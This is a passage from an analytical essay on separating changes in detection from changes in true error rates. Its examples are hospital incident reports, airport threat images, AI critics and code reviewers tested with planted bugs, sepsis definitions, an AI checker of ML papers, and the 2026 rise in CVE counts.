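England has by far the most data on the question. Its National Health Service (NHS) set up the National Reporting and Learning System in 2003 to collect reports from all its hospitals. Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, counted 66,931 reports from acute hospitals between 2003 and 2005, and 1,093,091 in a single year by 2013. The number grew because hospitals were still joining the system in the early years and staff got used to reporting, not because English hospitals became that much more dangerous in a decade.

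The first study to compare hospitals, *Trends in healthcare incident reporting and relationship to safety and quality data* (Hutchinson, Young and colleagues, 2009), covered the early months of the system. It found that hospitals with more reports had better safety culture scores in the NHS staff survey and better risk management ratings from the body that handles legal claims against the NHS. The number of reports had no apparent link with death rates.

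Hospitals that reported more incidents had a smaller share of falls among their reports. A fall is hard to overlook and easy to describe, so hospitals with weak reporting may record little else. The smaller share suggests that the extra reports at higher-reporting hospitals came partly from staff recording a wider range of incidents.

Howell and colleagues repeated the comparison with data from 2011, when reporting was much more common. The typical hospital had 5.9 reports per 100 admissions. The correlation between a hospital's reporting rate and its death rate, adjusted for the patients' illnesses, was −0.01. The reporting rate's correlation with patients' ratings of their care was 0.09, which wasn't significant.

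The staff survey asks people whether they have seen an incident in the last month and whether they have reported one. Staff at hospitals with high reporting rates were more likely to have reported an incident (correlation 0.18), but not significantly more likely to have seen one (0.09). If the extra reports came from extra errors, one would expect staff to have seen more errors too. However, the two correlations are close, and an error that nobody noticed wouldn't appear in either answer.

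Reporting was also more common where staff said that their hospital encouraged it (0.26) and less common where they said that the hospital punished people involved in incidents (−0.18). These relationships are weak. Even the strongest accounts for only about 7% of the variation between hospitals, so most of the variation must have other causes, possibly including real differences in safety.

The paper's abstract says that hospitals with more reports faced fewer legal claims, but its tables don't support that. The correlation between claims per bed and the overall reporting rate was −0.15 and not statistically significant. Hospitals that reported more actual harm faced more claims, and reports of harm were less common at hospitals with more doctors per bed. Reports of harm may therefore track real safety better than the total does, since staff have less discretion about them. But Howell and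 colleagues made many comparisons, and a few would come out significant by chance.

The lack of a clear link between reporting rates and death rates is only limited evidence about safety. With about 148 hospitals, a correlation of −0.01 is compatible with a true value from about −0.17 to 0.15. Death rates are also a poor measure of error. Howell and colleagues cite research showing that this kind of death rate is only weakly associated with the share of deaths that better care could have avoided. Hospitals that report more could be somewhat safer or somewhat less safe, and both studies could have missed the difference.

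In 2015 the UK Statistics Authority refused to give the figures the status of National Statistics, its mark of quality. In its *Assessment of compliance with the Code of Practice for Official Statistics*, it objected that NHS England, which published the figures, didn't know how complete they were, and warned of the risk of "inappropriate decisions". Hospitals had to report incidents that caused at least moderate harm, but reporting the rest was voluntary. NHS England was then developing a successor system, which it hoped would make reporting more complete. If it succeeded, the number of reports would rise again for reasons unrelated to the quality of care.

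### Staff reports and patient charts

Reviewing patients' charts shows how much staff reports leave out. Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten*, studied 795 patients who stayed at three large US hospitals in October 2004. Trained reviewers, usually nurses and pharmacists, searched each chart for "triggers", such as an abnormal laboratory result or a dose of an antidote. When they found one, they investigated whether medical care had harmed the patient, and a doctor checked their conclusions. The researchers compared the results with the hospitals' incident reports and with an automated search of billing codes.

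| Method | Adverse events found | Share of all 393 |
|---|---|---|
| Chart review | 354 | 90.1% |
| Billing codes | 35 | 8.9% |
| Staff reports | 4 | 1.0% |

The three numbers add up to 393, so either no two methods found the same event or some events were counted twice. Either way, staff reports contained only about 1% of the harm. They included none of the 22 events in the two most severe categories, which included death. At one hospital, chart review found 161 events, while staff reported none.

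Classen and colleagues chose the three hospitals because they had invested heavily in safety, including in their reporting systems. The study counted all harm from medical care, whether or not it was preventable, and staff may see no reason to report a known side effect or an infection after difficult surgery. Staff may therefore have reported more than 1% of errors. The institute that developed the chart review method partly funded the study, and all the researchers had ties to the institute.

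Other audits have found higher shares. Howell and colleagues cite a study in which an English hospital's reports identified about 5% of the incidents that had harmed patients. HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* put the figure for Medicare patients at 14%. When staff report so few incidents, small differences in reporting can distort comparisons between hospitals. If one hospital records 4% of its incidents and another records 6%, the second will have 50% more reports even if the quality of care is the same.

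The inspector general's office later repeated its study, so detection and harm can be tracked separately. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* found that 27% of hospitalized Medicare patients suffered harm in October 2008 and about 25% in October 2018. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that hospitals were asked about 266 of the later events. They had failed to record 49%, and for another 16% it was unclear whether they had. The recorded share therefore rose from 14% to between 35% and 51%.

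If the number of harmful events changed as little as the number of harmed patients, hospitals' records of harm per patient would have grown by a factor of 2.3 to 3.4 while actual harm stayed about level or fell slightly. Someone with only those records would have seen an alarming increase. The comparison is rough because the later figure also includes events that hospitals recorded in other surveillance systems, while the 2012 figure covers only incident reports.

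Staff also fail to report events for reasons other than fear. They explained 46% of the missed events by saying they hadn't considered them to be harm, and 18% by saying their hospital didn't normally record such things. A hospital that widened its definition of harm would record more events even if staff were just as afraid to report them.

### When people expect blame

Fear probably suppresses some reports. In Edmondson's study, according to Sutton, nurses in the two units where staff hardly ever reported errors said that "heads will roll" and that "you get put on trial". Nurses in the two units with the most reports described documenting mistakes as normal. In *Do leadership style, unit climate, and safety climate contribute to safe medication*, Farag, Tullai-McGuinness and Anthony (2017) found that nurses who expected a non-punitive response were more willing to report medication errors,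 although people may not act as they say they would.

A manager who treats a high count as bad performance can therefore bring the number down without preventing any errors. Suppose a unit makes 100 errors a month and staff report 20. After a few reprimands, they report 10. The unit still makes 100 errors, but the reprimands appear to have worked. Staff also learn less from each other's mistakes, so true errors may rise while the count falls. Financial penalties for recorded harm give whole hospitals a similar incentive to underreport.

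All this evidence is correlational, and places that punish staff for errors may also differ in other ways. A trial could settle this by randomly assigning some wards to a reporting system that guarantees no punishment, with outside reviewers auditing a sample of charts on every ward. If reports rose on those wards and the audited error rate didn't, the guarantee would have improved detection. If the audited rate fell as well, the guarantee would also have made care safer.

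### Ranking hospitals by their reports

Many people in the NHS came to see a high reporting rate as a good sign. The Health Foundation's *Is the NHS getting safer?* (2015) listed a sustained rise in reported incidents among recent improvements. NHS England also said its figures should be read as a measure of reporting culture, although it conceded that a hospital might report few incidents because it had few.

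Interpreting more reports as a sign of better reporting is better than treating every report as a failure, and the early English data give it some support. But both interpretations assume that only one of two unknown quantities varies, either the number of errors or the share that staff report. A hospital will also have more reports if its care deteriorates. Judging hospitals by how much they report would also give staff an incentive to raise the total by reporting more trivial incidents. About 70% of the English reports already concerned incidents that did no harm.

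Macrae (2015), in *The problem with incident reporting*, argues that the number of reports is a particularly poor measure of safety and that health services should stop using it as one. He points out that if staff repeatedly report the same kind of event, the hospital is good at reporting but bad at learning from the reports. A fall in reports isn't reassuring either, because staff may have grown tired of reporting a problem or stopped noticing it. Howell and colleagues also conclude that nobody should use reporting rates to assess a hospital's safety.

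Error reports are a poor basis for ranking hospitals, because studies disagree about whether hospitals with more reports are safer or less safe. A count of reports is much more useful alongside an estimate of the share of errors that staff report. To measure safety, each hospital could have outside reviewers read a few hundred randomly chosen charts a year by a fixed method. The reviewers could then check how many of the errors they found were already in the hospital's log, which would measure how fully staff report errors.

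### What aviation uses reports for

Hospitals took the idea of incident reporting partly from aviation. In the United States, pilots and others report near misses and unsafe conditions to the confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System. According to Healthcare IT News' *Another Look*, NASA runs the system as an independent agency, looks for patterns in the reports and publishes warnings in newsletters and online. The article credits the system with a central role in aviation's safety record, but says hospitals were mistaken to adopt the idea uncritically.

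The aviation industry can count airliner crashes without relying on staff reports, because crashes are almost impossible to miss. It can therefore use the reports to look for causes. Harm to patients is much easier to overlook, and many hospitals have used the same reports both to measure harm and to look for its causes.

In the airline system Macrae describes, a report prompts an investigation. It can be brief and even wrong, because the investigators will establish the facts. Staff send reports to a safety team that is independent of their managers and answers directly to the board, which makes it harder for a manager to suppress bad news or punish the person who sent it. In hospitals, reports often go to the staff member's own supervisor.

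Airlines deliberately use surveillance bias. When a safety team publicises a worrying problem, crews start to notice it and send in more reports, and the team learns more about how it happens. The resulting jump in the count is useless as a statistic, as Macrae says, but very helpful to an investigator. Airlines don't try to collect as many reports as possible, though, and their investigators worry that too many routine reports will hide the important ones. Falls account for about a fifth of the incidents in the English system, and Macrae suggests counting common falls by some other method and keeping incident reports for serious or surprising events.

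## Tests with planted errors and fixed detectors

Two kinds of test can separate a change in detection from a change in the work. Planting known errors measures the detection rate. A fixed-detector comparison applies the same detection method to old and new work, so a rise in the count can't come from a better detector.

### Threat images at airports

Airport security officers almost never see a real bomb, so the number of bombs they find is a poor measure of how many they would miss. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which the X-ray system sometimes adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's real bag and records whether the officer spots it. The share of these images that an officer spots is the officer's hit rate. At many European airports, officers whose hit rate is too low must retrain and pass a test before they can screen bags again.

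*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports a hit rate of 88% at one airport. The researchers asked 51 officers to rate 600 of the images for realism. About 34% looked unrealistic, for example because a weapon seemed to pass through another object, or because a gun lay on top of a small purse where no attacker would put it. This was true of 65% of the images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with the threat in a bag. The researchers conclude that the hit rate probably overstates how well officers would detect real threats.

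Visible flaws can explain only part of the 88% average detection rate. Even if officers caught every unrealistic image, they must have caught about 82% of the realistic ones. But officers could only point out flaws they noticed, and a real attacker may hide a bomb better than the software does, so the rate for real threats could be lower than 82%.

The planted images also change how officers search. People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear, and projection is partly meant to make threats appear more often. The hit rate therefore applies to officers who regularly see threats on their screens, and officers at an airport without projection might do worse.

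Comparisons between officers are more reliable, since those with higher hit rates also do better on a separate certification test. Comparisons over time require a stable set of images. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Congress's audit office, explains that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) may replace images that officers nearly always spot with harder ones. If officers improve while the images get harder, the hit rate can stay level. The national data also lacked results from nearly 14% of airports in fiscal year 2013. GAO has since marked its recommendation to collect complete data as implemented.

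TSA also runs covert tests, in which people posing as passengers try to carry prohibited items through a checkpoint. Like other planted errors, these items measure ordinary detection only if the people looking for them can't tell that they are planted. In 2015 a contractor ran these tests at 40 airports where local TSA staff had run them before. Officers did worse in the contractor's tests, and TSA concluded that the earlier results had probably been too good. It suspected that the local tests weren't really covert. At seven of the ten airports GAO contacted, officials described difficulty finding testers whom the officers wouldn't recognise.

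### AI critics

In 2022 and 2024, OpenAI researchers used planted errors to test whether AI could help people check the work of other AI systems. The models are now several generations old, but the experiments show how the number of errors recorded in the same work can vary widely.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to criticise short summaries of stories and articles. They then asked people to list as many faults in a summary as they could. Some worked alone, and others saw up to eight of the model's criticisms, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. Some summaries were deliberately misleading, and their writers had recorded the flaw they planted. These writers later checked whether people had found the planted flaw, and judged whether the other criticisms were valid.

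| Misleading summaries | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The help raised the detection rate for planted flaws by about two-thirds and the number of valid criticisms by about half. False alarms also increased. The figures imply about 0.23 invalid criticisms per summary without help and 0.39 with it. Each criticism was about as likely to be wrong as before.

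The two groups judged the same kinds of summaries, so the extra criticisms can't be due to worse writing, even though the records would suggest a decline in quality. People without help found fault with 54% of the model's honest summaries and rated them 5.6 out of 7 on average. People with help found fault with 78% and rated them 4.9 on average. Most of the extra criticisms were minor, but the number of serious ones also rose.

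In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. To make the bugs hard to find, the contractors checked that an AI critic missed each one at least once in three attempts, though the researchers didn't strictly enforce this rule. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in the programming language, then reviewed the code, typically spending about 50 minutes on each piece. CriticGPT, a model trained for the task, and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than these reviewers did.

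People who worked with CriticGPT wrote more complete reviews than people who worked alone. Their reviews also contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints, though fewer than CriticGPT's own, because people often deleted its suggestions. A critic that made more claims was more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to invent one. The researchers could adjust this balance with a single setting that rewarded longer reviews. A company that increased such a setting would record more bugs and more false alarms in the same code.

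Raters preferred the AI critic's reviews to human ones more than 80% of the time when the bugs were planted, but 63% of the time when ChatGPT had made the mistakes itself. The planted bugs were harder for people to spot and more severe on average. ChatGPT's own bugs were easier to spot than usual, because the researchers could only use ones that a person had already noticed. The two sets are biased in opposite directions, and neither measures how well the critic finds bugs that nobody has noticed.

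McAleese and colleagues also tried CriticGPT on answers that a first reviewer had called flawless. When it claimed to find a problem, a second reviewer who read the claim lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. In a separate check without AI criticism, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to 6% of the answers first rated flawless. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had picked out as faulty, so the two figures don't show that it quadrupled detection. Reviewers who have just read a criticism may also be too ready to agree with it.

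In a more recent test, described in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, so a journal that switched from the worst to the best could record more than twice as many errors in the same papers. Together, the systems caught 93. The seven errors they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Comparing the systems' lists could not have revealed this shared weakness. However, Litvak did not count false alarms, so a system could have scored well partly by flagging indiscriminately.

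### AI code reviewers in daily use

Large software developers now use AI reviewers every day. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's reviewer as a response to AI systems that write code faster than people can check it. In a talk of the same title, Trębacz (2025) said that the reviewer checked every proposed code change inside the company and that over 80% of developers' reactions were positive. According to a summary by ZenML, a software company, OpenAI's engineers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, and the tool was reviewing more than 100,000 changes a day for outside users.

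None of these figures measures how often the comments were right. Engineers may ignore a correct comment about a trivial bug, or make a harmless change to satisfy a mistaken one. Reactions, and the marks behind Anthropic's low figure for incorrect findings, come only from people who choose to leave them. To measure the false-alarm rate, a company could have engineers investigate a random sample of comments, including those the original developer ignored.

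*BitsAI-CR* (2025) describes a code review tool at ByteDance with more than 12,000 weekly users. Its "Outdated Rate" measures how often developers later change the lines the tool flagged. This doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the tool, but developers change many lines for unrelated reasons. The useful figure would be how much more often they change flagged lines than similar unflagged lines.

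*Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025) reports a survey in which the company's experts examined AI reviews of ten pieces of code. They complained of wrong variable types, irrelevant or completely incorrect comments, and wordiness. Ten examples are too few to estimate an error rate, and newer models probably do better.

Good results with planted bugs may not carry over to daily work. Trębacz said that real use revealed complications that fixed tests had missed, and that the reviewer did much better when it could read the surrounding code as well as the proposed change. The reviewer and the AI that writes much of the code are versions of the same model, so they may miss the same errors. Another risk Trębacz named is that developers might rely on the tool too much. If they check their own work less carefully because they expect the tool to catch their mistakes,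 the code will get worse and the tool will comment more often.

No public figures seem to show whether fewer defects reach users when companies adopt these tools. A company could test this by skipping AI review for a small, random share of low-risk changes. It could then compare how often engineers later had to undo or urgently repair low-risk changes made with and without AI review.

### A fixed definition of sepsis

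A fixed-detector comparison works without knowing the detection rate, as long as the rate stays the same. Suppose a detector finds 30% of errors. If true errors rise from 100 to 150, the number it finds rises from 30 to 45, which is the same 50% increase, even though it misses most of the errors. A constant number of false alarms makes the percentage rise look smaller than it is.

Rhee, Dantes and colleagues (2017), in *Incidence and Trends of Sepsis in US Hospitals*, used this method to study sepsis, which is life-threatening organ failure caused by an infection. Billing records suggested that sepsis was becoming much more common, but *Improving documentation and coding for acute organ dysfunction biases estimates* cites evidence that doctors and billing staff were recording it more diligently, because they were more aware of it and hospitals earn more for sicker patients.

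Rhee and colleagues therefore applied one definition of sepsis to the electronic records of 7.8 million hospital stays between 2009 and 2014. A patient counted as having sepsis if doctors had tested the blood for infection and given new antibiotics for at least four days (or fewer if the patient died or moved elsewhere). The patient also had to show a sign of organ failure, such as a sharp fall in kidney function or the need for a ventilator.

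| Average change per year, 2009–2014 | Billing codes for sepsis | Fixed definition |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hospital patients with sepsis | +10.3% | +0.6% |
| Share of sepsis patients who died in hospital | −7.0% | −3.3% |
| Share who died in hospital or left for a hospice | −4.5% | −1.3% |

Over five years, the billing codes imply a rise of 63% and the fixed definition a rise of 3%. The 3% figure is uncertain, ranging from a fall of 11% to a rise of 19%, but even a 19% rise is far below 63%.

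Hospitals got better at recording sepsis. Among patients who met the fixed definition, the share with a sepsis code rose from 24.9% to 30.5%. This 1.2-fold increase is too small to explain the whole rise in codes, so hospitals must also have given the code more often to patients who did not meet the definition. Some of these patients may not have had sepsis. Others probably had milder sepsis, which would help explain why the death rate among coded patients fell so steeply.

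The apparent fall in deaths is misleading for another reason. Under the fixed definition, fewer sepsis patients died in hospital, but more were discharged to a hospice, and the change in the two outcomes combined was not statistically significant. An independent measure of harm can therefore shift too, if people start dying somewhere it doesn't cover.

Doctors who reviewed 510 patient records judged that the fixed definition caught about 70% of sepsis cases, and that about 30% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. These errors would distort the trend only if their rates changed over the period.

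A high level of lactate in the blood is a sign of sepsis, but this part of the definition would have caused that problem because hospitals were testing for lactate more and more often. Rhee and colleagues decided in advance to leave it out of their main comparison. When they included it, sepsis appeared to rise by a statistically significant 3.5% a year. The rule for a high lactate level never changed, but more patients had a test result to which it could apply. A detector is fixed only if the information it receives also stays the same. More frequent blood tests for infection could have affected the main comparison in the same way.

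Recorded cases do not always grow faster than real ones. *Population Sepsis Incidence, Mortality, and Trends in Hong Kong* reports that from 2009 to 2018, two methods based on billing-style diagnosis codes showed sepsis falling by 2.9% and 4.0% a year, while clinical criteria showed it rising by 2.8% a year.

### One AI checker for several years of papers

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a single AI checker over 2,500 papers on AI published at two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, and in the journal TMLR. The checker used OpenAI's GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or numbers in the text that contradict a table. A second pass by the same model removed some false alarms.

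| Mistakes flagged per paper | Earliest papers | 2025 papers | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS (from 2021) | 3.8 | 5.9 | 55% |
| ICLR (from 2018) | 4.1 | 5.2 | 27% |
| TMLR (from 2022–23) | 5.0 | 5.5 | 10% |

Most of the mistakes were minor, but some were not. In one paper, an error in probability theory invalidated three of the four main theoretical results.

The researchers examined 316 mistakes that the checker had flagged in 60 papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. They then planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker caught 60.0% of them (its recall). If both rates apply to all 2,500 papers, the average of 4.7 flagged mistakes per paper implies about 6.5 actual mistakes.

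The reliability of the trend depends on whether these rates were the same for old and new papers, but Bianchi and colleagues give only overall figures for the period. False alarms alone are unlikely to explain the rise at NeurIPS. If 17% of the flags in the 2021 papers were false and the number of real errors found per paper stayed the same, nearly half of the flags in the 2025 papers would have to be false to account for the rise.

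A change in the detection rate is harder to rule out. If the checker caught 47% of the errors in the 2021 papers and 73% of those in the 2025 papers, the average would be the measured 60%, and the count would rise by 55% with no increase in true errors. That is a large difference for papers written four years apart, but a test on five papers can't exclude it. A shift from errors in the text to errors in the mathematics could explain only part of such a rise. The checker found 67% of planted errors in mathematics and 56% of those in ordinary text, so even a complete shift would raise the count by only about a fifth.

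Other differences between old and new papers could make the true rise larger than it seems. The checker found that a 2018 paper had overstated a dataset's size a hundredfold. It had no search tool, so the real size must have come from its training data. A model's training data probably includes more about older, widely discussed datasets, which would help it find errors in older papers. Some researchers may also have used AI to check recent papers before publishing them, which would have removed the mistakes that an AI checker finds most easily.

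The papers also changed. NeurIPS began requiring appendices in the main file in 2024–2025, which gave the checker more material to check. Bianchi and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on only the first ten pages of each NeurIPS paper, and the number of mistakes still rose. But those pages may contain more equations than they used to, so authors could be making more mistakes per paper without being more careless. At ICLR, which has generally kept appendices in the main file, the rise was about half as large over a longer period. True errors per paper have probably increased, but by an uncertain amount.

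Combining the two methods would give a much clearer answer. Researchers could plant the same types of error in papers from every year to see whether the checker's detection rate had changed. Experts who don't know when the papers were published could also verify a sample of its findings from each year. The checker costs less than 50 cents per paper, so most of the expense would be the experts' time.

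Software companies could do the same with their own code, because they usually keep every earlier version. They could run today's reviewer on changes from before they adopted it and compare the results with recent ones. They would need to give the reviewer the code as it stood at the time, without later corrections, and use a model that was not trained on those corrections. Otherwise the reviewer might find old bugs more easily just because it had access to the corrections.

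## Software vulnerability counts and bug bounties

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, for example to steal data or take control of a computer. It is usually a latent error, which may sit in the code for years before anyone notices it. Using a vulnerability in an attack is called exploiting it, and attackers seem never to exploit most vulnerabilities.

The main public list of software flaws is the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, which gives each publicly known flaw a number so that everyone can refer to it the same way. Hundreds of organisations, including many software companies, can issue these numbers. The US government's National Vulnerability Database republishes the entries with additions such as severity scores.

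The number of newly recorded vulnerabilities depends on how hard people look for them. Companies can pay for more searching by offering bug bounties, which are rewards for outsiders who report vulnerabilities.

### What bounties do to the count

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) covers the bounties for Chrome and Firefox. Over three years, Google paid about $580,000 in 501 bounties for Chrome, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 in 190 bounties for Firefox. Bounty hunters found 28% of the vulnerabilities in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's. If nobody else would have found those flaws in the same period, the bounties raised Chrome's count by 39% and Firefox's by 32% without any change in the code.

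The number of bounties is a poor way to compare how many flaws Firefox and Chrome had. Mozilla paid a flat $3,000 per flaw. Google paid less than half that on average but offered much larger prizes for the best finds. It received 2.6 times as many reports for the same money. Chrome may have had more flaws, but the reward schemes could also explain the difference.

In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2017), Maillart, Zhao and colleagues studied 35 bounty programmes on HackerOne, a website that runs them for companies. Each researcher could expect to find only a limited number of flaws in any one programme, so companies needed a supply of new people with different skills. The chance of finding a flaw fell with time since launch, t, roughly as 1/t^0.4, so after ten months it would be about 40% of what it was after one month.

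A new bounty therefore tends to produce a peak in reports and then a decline, like the backlog curve described earlier. But the number of remaining flaws may be falling more slowly than the number of reports, because newly launched programmes also draw researchers away from older ones.

*Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) tested more directly whether old code runs out of flaws. It traced each vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers emphasise security, to the version in which it first appeared. Of the vulnerabilities reported over the seven and a half years studied, 62% were already in the code at the start. People reported these old flaws less and less often, so the supply seemed to be shrinking, but slowly. Half of the old flaws survived at least 2.6 years into the study.

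The decline could also mean that people were looking less hard. Even if effort was constant, the result applies only to flaws that people could find with the methods of the time. A much better detector could find many more flaws in the same code.

### The surge of 2026

CVE.ICU, a website that tracks the CVE catalogue, counted 48,150 new CVEs in all of 2025 and 97,664 in 2026 by 14 November (as cited in Cornelißen, *100.000 CVEs*, 2026). Other totals for 2026 come from The Star's *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026* (2026); the website Zero Day Clock; the US cybersecurity agency CISA, as cited in Greig's *Google* (2026); and the security company VulnCheck, in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

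| New CVEs in 2026, up to | Total | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| 27 July | 45,207 | National Vulnerability Database (The Star) |
| End of August | 57,883 | Zero Day Clock |
| Late September | Over 67,000 | CISA (Greig) |
| 9 November | 93,450 | VulnCheck |
| 13 November | Over 100,000 | VulnCheck (Cornelißen) |
| 14 November | 97,664 | CVE.ICU (Cornelißen) |

The totals differ mainly because they cover different lengths of time, and the pace kept increasing. The catalogue grew by about 220 entries a day up to late July, 360 a day in August and well over 500 a day from late September to early November. In the middle of the year, FIRST, an international association of security teams, forecast about 66,000 entries for the whole of 2026, a figure the catalogue passed in September.

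VulnCheck's two November totals imply more than 6,500 new entries in four days, when the recent pace would have produced about 2,300. Microsoft's monthly batch of fixes came out between the two counts and may explain some of the difference, but VulnCheck may also have used different rules for each count. Trackers can differ in how they date entries and whether they include withdrawn ones.

A company that keeps its own list of vulnerabilities can get a very different total and growth rate. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counts 21,667 disclosures in the first half of the year, 8% more than in the previous period. VulnCheck's figures imply about 35,000 CVEs in those six months, a rise of 45%.

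Some companies' figures rose much faster than the catalogue's. The Star's article, a Bloomberg story, reports that Oracle fixed 1,449 vulnerabilities in its July update, compared with 309 a year earlier. Microsoft disclosed 642 in July, nearly five times as many as in July 2025, although The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026) puts the July figure at 622. A recent Chrome update fixed 433, up from 11 in an equivalent update a year earlier. Google staff had reported 401 of the 433.

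### Old flaws, more software or worse code

Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security, a company that models security data, gave a talk called "The Vulnpocalypse is Cancelled" at a forum held by the CVE Program (2026), which runs the catalogue. He argued that people are getting better at finding and documenting vulnerabilities, and that more organisations now report them. This would mean that most of the additional flaws being recorded were already there.

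FIRST also attributes the rise to growth in the amount of software and to people examining more of it. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) summarises FIRST's view that many open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse, are only now getting sustained scrutiny. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) adds that GitHub, a website that hosts code, and VulnCheck have been entering old records that were missing from the catalogue. Those entries raise the count even though the flaws aren't new discoveries. Gamblin co-wrote FIRST's forecast, so it isn't independent support for his view.

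AI-written code may also be adding new flaws. Programmers using AI produce far more code, so the number of flaws would rise even if the number per line stayed the same. It would rise further if they checked the code less carefully. Many of these flaws may never reach the catalogue, because people also use AI to make small, throwaway programs that no registry covers.

Knowing when each flaw entered the code would help separate these explanations. Suppose people found 100 flaws in a product in 2025 and 1,000 in 2026. If 950 of the 1,000 were already in the code in 2023, code written since then can account for very little of the rise. If 700 entered the code in the past year, the programmers have probably been writing more code or worse code.

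Dates alone wouldn't show whether programmers had become less careful, because a better detector finds more new flaws as well as more old ones. Researchers would also need to run the same detector on each year's code and compare the number of flaws it finds per thousand new lines. To measure the effect of examining more software, they could separately count the flaws in products that had few or no earlier entries.

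The published totals date each flaw by when it entered the catalogue, not when it entered the code. The available evidence on age comes from individual companies and mostly suggests that the flaws are old. Mozilla used Anthropic's models to search for old bugs in Firefox's browser engine, and fixed 271 bugs for a single release. Dudley and Burke (2026), in *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever*, report that an Anthropic model called Mythos found hundreds of bugs in Microsoft products, many of which rely on decades-old code. Chrome's figures also suggest old flaws, because worse programming could explain them only if Chrome's programmers had made about 39 times as many mistakes as a year earlier.

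Detection has improved. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that AI models found under 20% of the known vulnerabilities in a test called CyberGym at the beginning of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. The test uses a fixed set of vulnerabilities, so worse code can't explain the rise. The models may do worse on flaws that nobody has found before, especially if their training data included descriptions of the ones in the test.

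Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* used a statistical model to find dates when the growth rate of the CVE catalogue changed. The model assumes that the monthly count grows by a steady percentage between those dates. The paper found that growth had already sped up in October 2022, before AI tools could have had much effect. Among the 100 organisations that issue the most CVE numbers, only 24 had sped up measurably in the 18 months before the analysis.

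This suggests that the early part of the surge was concentrated in certain places. If programmers everywhere had begun to write worse code, more of the 100 might have published faster, but better detection might have had the same effect, since anyone can use an AI model to look for flaws. Publishing an entry takes human work, and a company with too few reviewers will publish at a steady pace however many flaws people report. The analysis also came before the busiest months of 2026.

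Better detection probably explains most of the surge, and wider cataloguing some of it. The evidence is too limited to tell how much AI-written code adds. Companies could find out fairly easily from their own code histories.

### Flaws that attackers use

The number of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit is a better measure of harm than the number that people find. Exploitation should eventually rise along with the number found if the code has got worse, because attackers would have more flaws to use, but it should stay level or fall if companies are finding old flaws and fixing them in time.

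*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counts 495 vulnerabilities for which VulnCheck first saw evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026. This was 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of new CVEs rose by 45%. The exploited vulnerabilities equaled 1.4% of the number of new CVEs, down from 1.9% a year earlier and a peak of 2.7% in late 2023.

The number of exploited flaws can rise even when the percentage exploited holds steady or falls. If attackers exploit 1.4% of flaws, an increase from 50,000 flaws to 100,000 doubles the number exploited from 700 to 1,400. The absolute numbers therefore matter more, and they increase in all three available comparisons. The 2025 figures in the first and last rows come from VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation* and *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026).

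| Exploited flaws | 2025 | 2026 | Change per month | Change in new CVEs per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck, first half of each year | 432 | 495 | +15% | about +55% |
| Google, all of 2025 and eight months of 2026 | 127 | 141 | +67% | +80% |
| VulnCheck, all of 2025 and 2026 to mid-November | 884 | 1,363 | +77% | +133% |

Cornelißen attributes the figure of 1,363 in the last row to VulnCheck and says that the exploited share was still about 1.4%. If the figure is comparable with the 495 for the first half, the number of flaws that attackers began to exploit each month more than doubled after June. However, Zero Day Clock, which combines several lists including VulnCheck's, had only 674 by the end of August. The 1,363 may include flaws that the other counts leave out. Until someone explains the difference, the conclusion that exploitation has barely risen applies only to the first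 half of the year.

Google's figures also give some reason for concern. In the report that Greig covers, Google attributes the rise to attackers quickly turning high-risk flaws into working attacks, not to a surge in flaws that attackers used before the software's makers knew of them. Google suggests that AI may be helping attackers use a fix to work out how to attack computers that don't have it yet.

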